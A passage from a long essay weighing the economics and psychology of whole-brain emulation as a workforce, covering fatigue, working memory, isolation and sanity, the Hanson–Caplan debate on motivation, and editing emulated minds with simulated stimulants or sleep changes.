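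Slate Star Codex illustrates the method with a surgeon who performs five operations a day and does not need to remember the previous day's patients. The emulated surgeon gets one good night's sleep. Its owner copies it in the morning, lets it operate until it starts to tire, then deletes it and starts again from the rested copy. Holidays can work the same way. One emulation could spend every day on holiday while a thousand copies that remember only that pleasant life each work a 24-hour shift, so 99.9 per cent of the emulations would be working at any moment. Van Dongen's results suggest that 24 hours is too long, since lapses mount after about 16 hours awake, but the owner could replace the copies sooner.

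Preparing the original adds little hardware time per copy when many copies are made from it. If the original spends 24 hours resting and reading up on the work before it is copied a thousand times, that comes to less than a minute and a half per copy.

Instructions that differ from task to task are a larger expense. A copy knows nothing that happened after its owner saved the file, so somebody has to tell it what has changed and what to do, and it has to report back before it ends. If a task takes t minutes and this briefing and reporting take m, each minute of useful work costs

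(t + m)/t

minutes of hardware. An hour's task with 15 minutes of briefing costs 1.25 hours of hardware per hour of work, which is still a good bargain. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give 238 words a minute as the speed at which adults read non-fiction, so those 15 minutes are enough for about 3,600 words. When the briefing takes as long as the job, the cost reaches 2.0, and the employer might as well keep a permanent worker who puts in 12 hours a day. Short-lived copies therefore suit work like examining an X-ray or translating a letter better than work like advising a client whose affairs take hours to explain.

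All this assumes that the copies agree to be deleted. Shulman expected that copies who cared mainly about themselves would rather escape, and that the method would work best for emulations that believed their deletion served a goal they shared with the other copies.

### Learning and long projects

A copy that ends after an hour loses whatever it learned in that hour. Keeping the copies running would not solve this, because their experience would be scattered among them. If a hundred copies of a lawyer each spend a day on a different case, they gain a hundred days' experience in total, but each copy has only one day of it. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied to Shulman that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks into a single mind. He argued that a firm that always started again from one master copy would innovate less. It would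 have to choose the copy that was best on average, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Shulman's paper suggests that a firm could teach thousands of copies of an emulation by different methods, test them, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. Its successors would inherit everything it had learned, but what the other copies learned would be lost unless they wrote it down. The method therefore suits a skill that one mind can master, such as surgery, better than knowledge spread over thousands of cases.

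Long projects raise a similar problem, because a programmer who has spent three months on a large system needs to remember it, whereas the surgeon in the example can forget each patient. Shulman proposed that an emulation should first learn what a long job requires. Its owner would then save a new snapshot and use copies of it for short parts of the work. One emulation still has to live through the project, sleeping at night, to provide the snapshots. If sleep also helps to sort memories, this emulation would need it for that as well as to relieve tiredness.

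The saving then depends on how the work divides. Let s be the share of a project that the continuing emulation must do itself because it depends on remembering everything so far. If that emulation works 12 hours in 24 and short-lived copies do the rest, an hour of work on the project costs

2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s

hours of hardware, before any briefing. A project that needs the continuing mind for a tenth of its hours costs 1.1 per hour worked. One that needs it for nine tenths costs 1.9, which is hardly cheaper than using no copies at all.

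Over much longer periods, Hanson argues, brains become less flexible as they adapt to their surroundings, as other complex systems do. He expects emulations to be most productive at 50 or more years of experienced life, depending on the job, and to lose out to younger ones within a few centuries. No one has lived long enough to test the longer estimate. In another passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson cites studies of artists that found a peak near 50 for some painters. Those who work by trial and error tend to do their best work between about 46 and 52, and those who start from a clear idea between 24 and 34.

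An employer could avoid this ageing by restoring an archived copy. An emulation restored from 30 years earlier would be as adaptable as it was then, but it would know nothing from the 30 years since. Retraining it would cost little per copy if the employer needed thousands of copies, but a lot for a job that needs only one or two people. Inflexibility would therefore most limit the use of rare specialists whose value comes from decades of experience.

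### Four items and ten bits per second

Starting a fresh copy of an emulation removes tiredness but not narrow attention. The best-known measure of narrow attention is the capacity of working memory. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, Nelson Cowan (2001) argued that this capacity is smaller than the figure of about seven items that psychologists had long used. He collected experiments that prevented people from repeating items to themselves or grouping several into one, as when they remember "1066" as a single date, and found that adults could usually keep only three to five items in mind.

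However, a single item can hold a lot. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters recall positions by grouping pieces into patterns that beginners don't know. Each place in a master's memory therefore holds several pieces. Training eases the limit in this way, and an emulation's owner can spread the cost of training over many copies. But a problem that nobody has met before offers no familiar patterns for grouping its parts.

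Another measure is the speed of deliberate thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated it at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their simplest example is a fast copy-typist. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a typist at 120 words a minute, with five characters to a word, produces

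2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers cannot be the whole explanation, because tasks with little movement give similar rates. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards takes in about 18. Across all the tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey, the rates range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising strings of ones and zeros, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They regard many of these numbers as accurate to within a factor of two. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap they study, between these rates and the roughly one billion bits per second that the eyes and other senses take in.

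Zheng and Meister link this slowness to the fact that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another. They trace the habit to the first animals with nervous systems, which used them to steer towards food and away from danger. Such an animal could move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for a brain that could follow several routes at once. They argue that human thought took over this machinery and so follows one path through ideas at a time.

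This explains why one train of thought was once enough, but it explains less well why people still have only one. Zheng and Meister note that following a hundred conversations at a party would be useful, and that nobody has identified what in the brain imposes the limit. They estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains, so a shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot have many thoughts in parallel. Builders of emulations could therefore copy the limit without knowing how to lift it.

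The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 with *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times (2024) that he found the case convincing for conscious tasks. Their criticism would matter for an emulation that operated a robot body, but less for one in a virtual office, whose job consists mostly of deliberate choices.

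Work with a low bit rate can still be valuable. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so pressing the right key a little harder adds nothing. By the same measure, a doctor who thinks for an hour about whether to operate produces one bit, or 0.0003 bits per second, but the value to the patient depends on whether the decision is right. A high bit rate matters much more in jobs that consist of taking in large amounts of material, such as searching a million documents or watching hundreds of cameras.

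An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would reach 10,000 bits per second of real time, but it would still hold only about four items in mind at once.

Slow thought also limits how much copies can teach each other. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in clear spoken English at about 13 bits per second, which is close to the rate at which they learn. If one copy tried to tell another everything it had learned in a day, doing so would take most of another day. Copies would have to pass on summaries, as colleagues do, and would lose details that neither copy realised would matter.

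### Notes, notation and software

People have used tools to get around their small working memories for thousands of years, and emulations could use all the same ones. Even words help, since a number word lets a speaker store a quantity as a single item. Xie and Alanwar cite research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match one large set of objects to another without error while both are in view, but they make mistakes when they have to remember the quantity.

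Mathematical notation extends the same trick by giving a long expression a short name. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for the proof-checking program Lean. Many of the library's definitions build on earlier ones. The length of a definition written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, but the version mathematicians read stays about the same length. In 1911, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead praised good notation for "relieving the brain of all unnecessary work".

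These aids compensate for limited memory, but using them takes time. Suppose an engineer must check whether any of a design's 40 requirements conflict. With a written list, the engineer can compare them two at a time. Checking all 780 pairs at ten seconds each takes a little over two hours. If three requirements can conflict even when each pair is compatible, the engineer must also check 9,880 sets of three, which takes more than 27 hours at the same rate.

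Copies could split that checking and finish it in minutes, because one mind can easily hold each set of three, but the employer would still pay for all 27 hours and for briefing every copy. Software could do the checking for almost nothing if somebody could define exactly what counts as a conflict. The emulation would still have to find the conflicts that only a knowledgeable person would recognise, by going through the list in the same small groups as a human engineer would.

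## Evolved motives and mental health without a body

Tiredness and narrow attention would lower an emulation's output, but Eli Dourado predicts that it would produce almost nothing, because a human mind without a body would go insane. Even an emulation that stayed sane would need a reason to work hard for its owner, and its motives would be the ones evolution gave people.

### Dourado's argument

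Dourado begins by arguing that people are already poorly adapted to modern life. Human bodies evolved in the Palaeolithic, before farming, yet people now eat grain and sweets and sit at desks all day. Culture adapts to such changes fairly quickly, physiology adapts much more slowly, and an emulation's physiology would not evolve at all. An emulation has no body and can't get cancer or heart disease, so Dourado sees mental illness as the main threat to its health.

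Dourado thinks that moving from office work to life as software would be an even larger change than moving from foraging to office work, and by a wide margin. Builders could soften the change by simulating a Palaeolithic diet and the signals the brain normally gets from sunlight and exercise, but for every factor they controlled, there would be perhaps thousands that nobody had considered. Dourado concludes that emulations would almost certainly go insane, and doubts that later attempts would turn out much better.

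As evidence for the first step, Dourado writes that 15 per cent of people in developed countries are severely depressed, including 4 per cent of preschool children. The first figure looks too high. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, cite figures showing that 21 per cent of American adults had some mental illness in 2020 and 5.6 per cent had a serious one. Severe depression is only one of the serious illnesses, so it can hardly have affected 15 per cent. Dourado may be counting everyone who becomes depressed at some point in life, a much larger group than those severely depressed at any one time.

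One adult in five is still a lot, but Dourado would need comparable figures for foragers to show that modern life is the cause. Four adults in five had no mental illness that year, so an employer would have plenty of healthy people to scan.

### People in empty surroundings

Nobody has lived as software, so the nearest evidence comes from people in unusually empty or confined places. The best-known experiments took place at McGill University in Montreal in the 1950s. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes one in which 13 male students earned 20 dollars a day for lying on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle. They wore translucent masks that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch. The steady hum of fans and an air conditioner covered outside sounds. The students had agreed to stay for three to six days but could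 leave at any time.

Nine of the 13 hallucinated. They usually saw lights or wallpaper-like patterns first, and some went on to see objects or whole scenes. They had little control over what appeared. When the experimenter suggested a bottle of beer, one student saw an empty bottle, upside down. In earlier McGill experiments under almost the same conditions, 18 of 29 students reported clear hallucinations, four were confident that they had none, and seven could not say whether they had been awake or when the experience had happened. The 18 began hallucinating after 33 hours on average, though one began after nine hours and another after 85. The McGill researchers also found that isolation left people confused and worse at solving problems, and these effects would matter more to an employer than the hallucinations.

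Doane then tried to find out which part of the isolation was responsible. Four more students wore the mask but could walk about, talk and listen to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, one for the first time during a walk outdoors. Doane also put five students who were already hallucinating into complete darkness. Their visions grew more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had stopped in three students and faded greatly in the other two. The hallucinations therefore seem to come mainly from seeing light without shapes. A virtual office is full of shapes, so the McGill results raise more concern about emulations with no proper senses than about those at a simulated desk. When the students took off their masks, walls and floors seemed to bend or shimmer, but for most of them this largely stopped within 20 minutes. Doane could not say whether people would recover as fast from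 much longer isolation.

Some of the effects may have come from the volunteers' expectations. In *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, Orne and Scheibe (1964) left 20 students alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, a sandwich and the sound of traffic and birdsong. Beforehand, ten of them met an experimenter in a white coat, saw a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", signed a forbidding release form and learned to use a red alarm button. The other ten were told they were only a control group. Afterwards the two groups differed on several tests and in general clinical appearance, and Orne and Scheibe concluded that expectation alone can produce the supposed effects of deprivation. A person who wakes up as an emulation after reading that emulations go mad would be in much the same position as the first ten.

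Expectation is probably not the whole explanation, since *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* offers initial evidence that such reports reflect a real change in perception. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) included a setting closer to a virtual office. The experiment compared 36 people in ordinary conditions, alone in a secluded office, and cut off from light and sound. In the office, participants noticed slightly more perceptual distortions and took slightly less pleasure in things than in ordinary conditions. Both effects were larger without light and sound.

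Research on long confinement fits an emulation's situation better in other ways. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on Antarctic stations and on Mars-500, a project that simulated a flight to Mars. Spending 105 days in the simulator did not significantly raise the activity of the volunteers' stress-hormone system. In the 520-day simulation, however, the volunteers had significantly more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva, and the electrical activity of their cortex fell. Moderate exercise may have offset some of this. Cortisol also rose in Antarctic crews and returned to normal at the end of their missions.

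Like office workers, these crews could see, move about and talk to colleagues, but they had the same few rooms and faces for months. Their hormone levels are evidence of strain, but that is much milder than the near-certain insanity Dourado predicts. Part of the strain in Antarctica may come from cold and altitude, which an emulation would not need to feel. An employer could also vary the scenery in a virtual office and supply regular days and nights more cheaply than a polar station can. But the crews kept their bodies, chose to go and knew roughly when they would return. Marazziti and colleagues conclude that the harm depends heavily on how long isolation lasts, whether people chose it and how vulnerable they were beforehand. An emulation that did not choose its isolation and did not know when it would end could suffer much more.

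Social contact matters as well. Marazziti and colleagues describe a study of 40 healthy adults who spent ten hours alone and, separately, ten hours without food. After the isolation, a reward-related part of the midbrain responded to social images much as it did to pictures of food after the fast. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at once, so an emulation would usually start work among people it already knew.

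### Simulated bodies and missing signals

Dourado calls emulations disembodied, but Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes a simulated body. A builder would have good reason to provide one, because an emulated brain would presumably still expect a whole body. Doane cites a survey of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93 per cent of the patients still felt the missing limb, and in some surveys most phantom limbs hurt.

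*Embodiment*, a blog post prompted by Hanson's book, advises people who hope to become emulations to have their whole bodies frozen, not only their heads, because the gut contains many neurons, hormones strongly affect the brain, and the brain constantly receives signals about the state of the body. Hanson replied that an emulation would want models of all this, but that a generic body might be enough. He was fairly sure that making a copy who remembers being a particular person requires that person's head, but less sure that it requires their body. A generic body could reduce costs, because builders could develop it once and use it for every emulation.

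The historian Michael Bess argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that even a machine with a complete body would also need parents, friends, enemies, jealousies, work and love to remain a human person. An emulated adult would at least remember its parents, and it could make friends and enemies among its colleagues. An employer might also be satisfied with an emulation that did not meet Bess's standard for a human person.

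Builders would not need to identify every factor on Dourado's list of unknowns. Sunlight, food and exercise affect a brain only through the nerves that lead into it and the substances that reach it in the blood. If builders reproduced those signals closely, they could supply the effects of a walk in the sun without knowing which parts of the walk mattered. But they would first have to record the signals in living people, and nobody can yet do that for every nerve.

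Some gaps would remain, and the danger depends on how likely each one is to matter. If n factors are missing and each has an independent probability q of being essential to sanity, the probability that none of them is essential is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 missing factors independently has a probability q of being essential to sanity, the chance that none is essential is 37 per cent when q is one in a thousand, but only about 1 in 23,000 when q is one in a hundred. Nobody knows the value of q. Most people stay sane after losing their sight, a limb or their freedom, so few single factors can be essential, but those people did not lose everything at once.

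How quickly an emulation breaks down also matters. An employer who starts a fresh copy every morning needs each copy to stay sane for only a day, and most of the McGill students who hallucinated took more than a day to start, even in the cubicle. A slow decline over months would do more damage to emulations that have to remember a long project.

### Breakdown from a faulty copy

An emulation could also go mad because its builders copied the brain badly. Krzanowski and Krzanowski, a philosopher and a psychiatrist, distinguish two sources of disorder. First, an emulation that reproduces all the functions of a human brain must also reproduce its capacity for mental illness. Second, like anything else people build, an emulation will have flaws, some of which may look like mental disorders. Dourado's prediction falls under the first, since it assumes an accurate copy of a mind that cannot cope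 with its new surroundings.

Small flaws in an emulation might cause trouble. Alcohol alters mood and judgement by changing the brain's chemistry slightly, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry could behave like someone permanently drunk. An error in how the connections between cells change with experience would be harder to notice, because the emulation might seem normal for hours and then drift from the original person over weeks.

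Copying would help builders tell whether a breakdown came from the virtual office or from a faulty model of the brain or body. They could run one copy in a detailed simulation of the person's own home and another in the office. If only the second copy fell ill, the office would be the likely cause. If both did, the builders should suspect the model. Better scans and neuroscience could correct a faulty model, so a breakdown caused by one is not an evolutionary constraint. An employer would get no work from the emulation in the meantime, but that would be a reason to wait for a better emulation. Dourado's argument is meant to apply to a perfect one.

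### Willing workers or frightened ones

Even if emulations stay sane, their owners must still motivate them to work. Hanson expects competition to favour people who are smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, because such people are more productive. He also expects emulations to be less miserable about their status than poor people in rich countries are, because nearly all emulations would be poor.

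The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that if owners can copy anyone, they should copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. Most of what Hanson predicts about emulations' social lives would then be wrong. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that even people who work extremely hard remain recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, or roughly twelve hours a day for six days. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and challenged Caplan to name any who are.

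Caplan also expected owners to use threats. Hanson notes in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, and infers that it motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because their workers would quit, which an emulation could not do. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly rely on other motives. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that torture would not make those people more productive in the long run.

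In a further reply to Hanson, Caplan objected that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to leave. As a counterexample, he cited the Soviet nuclear programme, in which Stalin's leading scientists could not flee, feared execution if they failed, and built a bomb quickly. Caplan agreed that Soviet and Nazi labour camps were unproductive, but said that their main aim was to crush enemies. The nuclear programme shows that frightened people can do complex work, but not that fear made them better at it. American scientists had already built a bomb in about three years without the threat of execution, and the Soviet team had spies' reports on the American design.

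Caplan's argument about information is harder to answer. Threats are wasteful when owners don't know what each worker can achieve, because an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine workers in ten. Owners of emulations could find out what each worker can achieve. In a later post, Caplan proposed creating a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then demanding the same performance from all the other copies. This would work best where output is easy to measure. If a researcher fails to have a good idea, the owner can't tell from a test on earlier copies whether this one was slacking or the problem was too hard.

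The historical evidence from slavery is inconclusive. Hanson reviewed the literature in *The Future of Slavery* and found that owners used pain and close control for work like rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton, but in complex jobs they more often let slaves decide how to do the work and keep some of their earnings. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan thinks that enslaved artisans got better treatment because owners could not judge their productivity accurately, a problem that copying emulations would remove. Bradley Hansen (2016) warned in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some statements in Hanson's review are wrong and others are open to dispute.

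Research on free workers supports Hanson on creative jobs. Rice Business' *What Motivation Is Behind Employee Creativity* describes an analysis of 191 samples, with about 52,000 people in total, that linked creativity to interest in the work itself and found that autonomy encourages this interest. Caplan could fairly reply that this research is weak evidence about people who cannot leave. But if Hanson is right, some evolved motives, such as curiosity and ambition, help make people good at creative work, and an owner who chose workers without them would lose output.

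Threats would also save an owner little money, because, as Hanson notes, owning slaves brings hardly any extra profit when wages are close to the cost of hardware. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so nobody would volunteer for them without expecting decent treatment. That protection might not last, since Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job for which slavery was more efficient. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so on his view the threats would hurt nobody. Anyone who thinks that emulations could suffer has a strong reason to forbid such treatment, however productive.

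### What choosing people can and cannot change

Both economists rely on choosing the right people to scan, and the numbers show how powerful this could be. Suppose that a job needs three traits, such as skill at the work, a liking for long hours and calm in isolation, and that only the top 1 per cent of people have enough of each. If the traits are independent, the number of people with all three among the world's eight billion is

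8,000,000,000 × 0.01³ = 8,000

Hanson's economy needs only about 1,000 people to supply most of its workers, so one in eight of those who qualify would have to agree. If employers also required a fourth trait, about 80 people would qualify, and if they required a fifth, probably one person or nobody would.

Real traits are rarely independent. More than 8,000 people will qualify if those who are good at a job also tend to enjoy it, but fewer will if the required traits seldom occur together. Hanson found that docility, which Caplan wants owners to select for, correlates most strongly with neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood that makes people less productive. Owners could still find people who are both docile and calm, but fewer than the calculation suggests.

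Mental stability is a promising trait to select for because people react differently to isolation. In the McGill experiments, some students hallucinated within hours while others never did. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* reports that a person's general proneness to hallucination best predicted their reaction. An employer could therefore test candidates before scanning them, then test a copy of each in the virtual office. If Dourado were right that every human mind would break down there, no candidate would pass both tests.

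Even where people differ, selection is limited to the best person alive. It could yield someone who holds five items in working memory instead of four, but not someone who holds fifty. It also cannot remove the need for sleep, which all candidates share. Going further would require altering the emulated brain itself.

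## Whether an emulated mind could be edited for work

An emulation is a file, and its owner can change any number in it, but knowing which numbers to change is much harder. Premise 3 of the case against emulated labour is that editing cannot remove the evolutionary constraints while the result remains an emulation. Whether this is true depends a lot on how much an owner could change without understanding the brain.

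### Tweaks and redesign

In his review at Slate Star Codex, Alexander compares tweaking an emulated mind to changing the background colour of a web page, which people who can't write web pages can usually manage with enough prodding at the code. One of Hanson's examples is an edit that suppresses sexual desire, perhaps with a switch that the emulation controls, because sex takes time and attention and emulations don't reproduce through it. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexual desire in living people.

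Tweaks could also be stronger and more precise than drugs. A drug spreads throughout the body, and doctors limit the dose to protect organs such as the heart and liver. A builder could imitate the drug's effect in only one small region of the emulated brain, and could reload a saved copy if the result was bad.

A redesign is a change so large that the emulation no longer works the way the scanned person's brain does. Increasing working memory from four items to forty would probably count, because a person's habits of planning, reading and conversation developed around the smaller number.

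Large changes usually require more understanding than small ones, but trial and error might produce a large change that nobody can explain. Deleting a single bad memory is a small change, yet it might require detailed knowledge of how that brain stores memories.

### Old software without its source code

Hanson expects little beyond tweaks, and he explained why by comparing the brain to old financial software. He asked readers of the mailing list to imagine receiving dozens of such programs, all doing similar jobs, as object code without the readable source code. They could run every program but would find it very hard to work out a clean, general design from them. Neuroscientists with dozens of scanned brains would have the same problem.

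Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the list, raised several objections. Programmers have used many different languages and methods, whereas human brains differ only slightly from one another. Scientific disciplines describe the brain, much as a programmer's comments describe source code. His main objection was that the brain organises itself from general principles and experience, rather than being written line by line. He argued that those principles are far smaller than the structures they produce, so a builder would need to learn only a few of them.

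Hanson answered that many ordinary programs also learn from data, and that old statistical software would be just as hard to redesign from its object code. He added that nobody knows whether the brain is more cleanly divided into separate parts than typical software, or whether the brain's few principles would work without masses of other detail.

The size of the human genome supports part of Smigrodzki's case. The genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. Most of the brain's detail must therefore come from growth and experience. But the genome's small size doesn't make it easy to understand. Biologists have had a nearly complete human genome sequence for more than twenty years and cannot yet explain how most of it affects thought.

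Smigrodzki also cited brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software bypass the spinal cord and several parts of the brain to let a person move a limb. Hanson replied that this one example does not show that brains are more modular than most software. The example also concerns the brain's output, where engineers can check directly whether the limb moved. Boredom and distractibility probably involve many parts of the brain at once, and nobody has a comparable way to bypass them.

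Hanson's comparison is more favourable to tweaks. Programmers often patch old object code by changing a few instructions and testing the result, even when they could not rewrite the program. They can do this because the program is easy to copy and they lose little if a patch fails. Both would also be true of an emulation.

### Experiments on thousands of copies

Shulman proposed editing emulations by trial and error. A firm would change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences, and try the changes on thousands or millions of copies. He expected most changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. The firm would delete the failures and use the hardware for further trials.

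Such trials would avoid a major difficulty of medical research, which is that patients differ from one another. Every copy would start from the same saved state. As a common rule of thumb, a trial that should detect a real effect four times out of five needs

n = 16/d²

subjects in each group, where d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results normally vary. Suppose that an emulation's hourly output has a standard deviation of 10 per cent and that a tweak raises the average by 2 per cent. Then d is 0.2 and each group needs 400 copies.

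Testing 10,000 possible tweaks, with 400 one-hour runs for each, would take four million hours of emulated work, or about 2,000 working years. The search could still be worthwhile. In an economy with a million emulated workers, a single tweak that raised output by 2 per cent would add as much output as 20,000 more workers, making up for the work spent on the search in about five weeks. About 250 useless tweaks would look helpful by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a firm could retest the promising ones with little extra work.

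Slow harms take much more testing to find. An hour's test cannot show that a tweak causes depression after six months. Watching 400 copies for a year of their own experience would take 3.5 million hours for one tweak, nearly as many as the whole search. Tweaks would therefore be far easier to approve for short-lived copies, which need to stay sane for only a day, than for emulations that must remember a long project.

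A firm could also repeat the process, starting each round with the best copies from the round before. This is an evolutionary search in which the firm selects the survivors. If every round raised output by 1 per cent, 70 rounds would double it. If each round took a week of the emulations' time, a firm running them at a thousand times human speed could finish all 70 in about 12 hours.

The gains might stop much earlier. An evolutionary search proceeds by small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, just as natural selection does. It is most likely to succeed where employers want something our ancestors did not need, such as hours of attention to a spreadsheet. It is less likely to help people hold more items in mind, because that would presumably have helped our ancestors too, and natural selection had a very long time to find any small changes that provided it. The exception would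 be changes that were ruled out by limits on food or skull size.

Firms would have strong reasons to try editing emulations for work. In a comment on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, a reader imagined researchers producing an emulation that does the same work with 10 per cent less computing. They could charge its copies 5 per cent of their wages for a licence and still undercut everyone else, earning a huge income in a large industry. Shulman thought the fees would be hard to collect because firms would be tempted to make unlicensed copies. He also warned that competition could push firms to adopt changes that raised output but increased the risk of insanity or altered the emulations' values. Selecting for output would not protect sanity or values unless firms also tested for them.

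### Simulated stimulants and reward switches

Alexander identifies two tweaks that employers would find especially useful. One is a simulated stimulant, which would keep an emulation focused on its work. The main drawbacks of stimulants today are addiction and damage to health, which he thinks would hardly matter for a mind that has no body and can be reloaded from a backup.

The other is control of the brain's reward centres. Stimulating them directly is known as "wireheading". An emulation that controlled its own reward centres could enjoy itself at any time and would no longer need leisure. An employer that controlled them could make the emulation want nothing except its current task, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. This control would also share a practical weakness with Caplan's threats, because an employer can reward only what it can measure. A researcher who felt bliss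 whenever a supervisor approved a report would learn to write reports that supervisors approve, whether or not the research was good.

Research on living people gives some reason to doubt that stimulants would help with difficult work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 a placebo and single doses of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil, in sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was given in each session. The participants solved "knapsack" problems each time, choosing the most valuable combination of items that stayed within a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of items that a person needs a systematic method.

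The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. But the chance of finding the best answer stayed at about half, and the average value of the knapsacks fell. Each move also added less value, apparently because people searched more randomly.

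People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, measured by the value they gained per move. The correlation between a person's two results was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. Employers using emulations would copy people who were already very good at their jobs, and those people may have the most to lose from a stimulant.

Other results are less discouraging. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot study of healthy men, found that methylphenidate reduced tiredness and improved memory a day after learning, and that caffeine improved sustained attention. Modafinil had no significant effect. The benefits were small, but the study found no losses in other abilities.

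None of these experiments tested a stimulant confined to one brain region, or one adjusted over thousands of trials to suit a single person. Someone building an emulation could do both and might get better results. For now, the evidence supports using simulated stimulants for dull work that needs persistence more than for work that needs a good method.

### Editing the need for sleep

People with familial natural short sleep, a trait found in a few families, sleep only four to six hours a night and feel well rested, according to *Total Wake*, a review of the limits to sleep reduction. Geneticists have linked the trait to mutations in several genes. In one family, two carriers of a mutation in the gene DEC2 slept 6.25 hours on average. Mice given a mutation in another gene, ADRB1, slept about 55 minutes less than ordinary mice.

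*The SIK3-N783Y mutation is associated with the human natural short sleep trait* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2025) linked a fifth gene to the trait. The Jerusalem Post reported that the carrier, a healthy woman of 70, believed she needed only three hours a night, but recordings of her movements showed that she averaged 6.3. According to Live Science's *Rare genetic mutation lets some people thrive on just 4 hours*, the mutation reduced sleep in mice by about 31 minutes, or by 54 minutes after the researchers had kept them awake.

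These mutations may have weaker effects in most people. As *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants* points out, geneticists found them by studying one or a few families chosen for their unusual sleep. Other genes or habits in those families could have contributed. A mutation might also act only while the brain is growing, so editing an adult emulation would be too late. An employer could avoid both problems by scanning a natural short sleeper.

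The saving would be moderate. A continuing emulation that sleeps for eight hours and works for 12 costs two hours of hardware per hour worked. If it slept for 6.25 hours and worked during the time it gained, the cost would fall to

24/13.75 = 1.75

hours. With four hours of sleep it would fall to 1.5, which is still well above the 1.0 for a fresh copy doing a one-hour task.

Drugs that act on orexin, a chemical that keeps the brain awake, are closer to what Hanson means by a tweak. People with narcolepsy type 1 have lost most of the neurons that make orexin, and they fall asleep during the day. New drugs imitate orexin by activating one of its receptors. *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Alzahrani and Harbi, 2026) reviews the evidence for oveporexton, which American regulators approved in August 2026 as the first drug of this type. Two 12-week trials with 273 patients measured how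 long patients could stay awake in quiet conditions. They lasted about five minutes at the start, and the drug added 13.8 to 20.1 minutes compared with a placebo.

Ali, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Efficacy and Safety of Oral Selective Orexin‐2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy*, combined five trials of three such drugs and found an average gain of 21.9 minutes. Side effects were nearly twice as common as with a placebo. One of the drugs had injured patients' livers, which would not be a problem for an emulation. Insomnia might be, since it affected 55 to 60 per cent of patients in the main oveporexton trials and 1 per cent of those on a placebo. However, the body takes about 23 hours to remove half of a dose of oveporexton, so some of it is still active at bedtime, whereas a builder could switch the simulated effect off instantly.

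These drugs do more than replace missing orexin. *Safety and pharmacodynamics of a single infusion of danavorexton in adults* describes a trial in idiopathic hypersomnia, a disorder that causes excessive sleepiness even though orexin levels are usually normal. One infusion made patients more wakeful and attentive. But these patients had a sleep disorder, and Ali and colleagues excluded trials that used only healthy volunteers, so it is uncertain how much a healthy, rested worker would gain.

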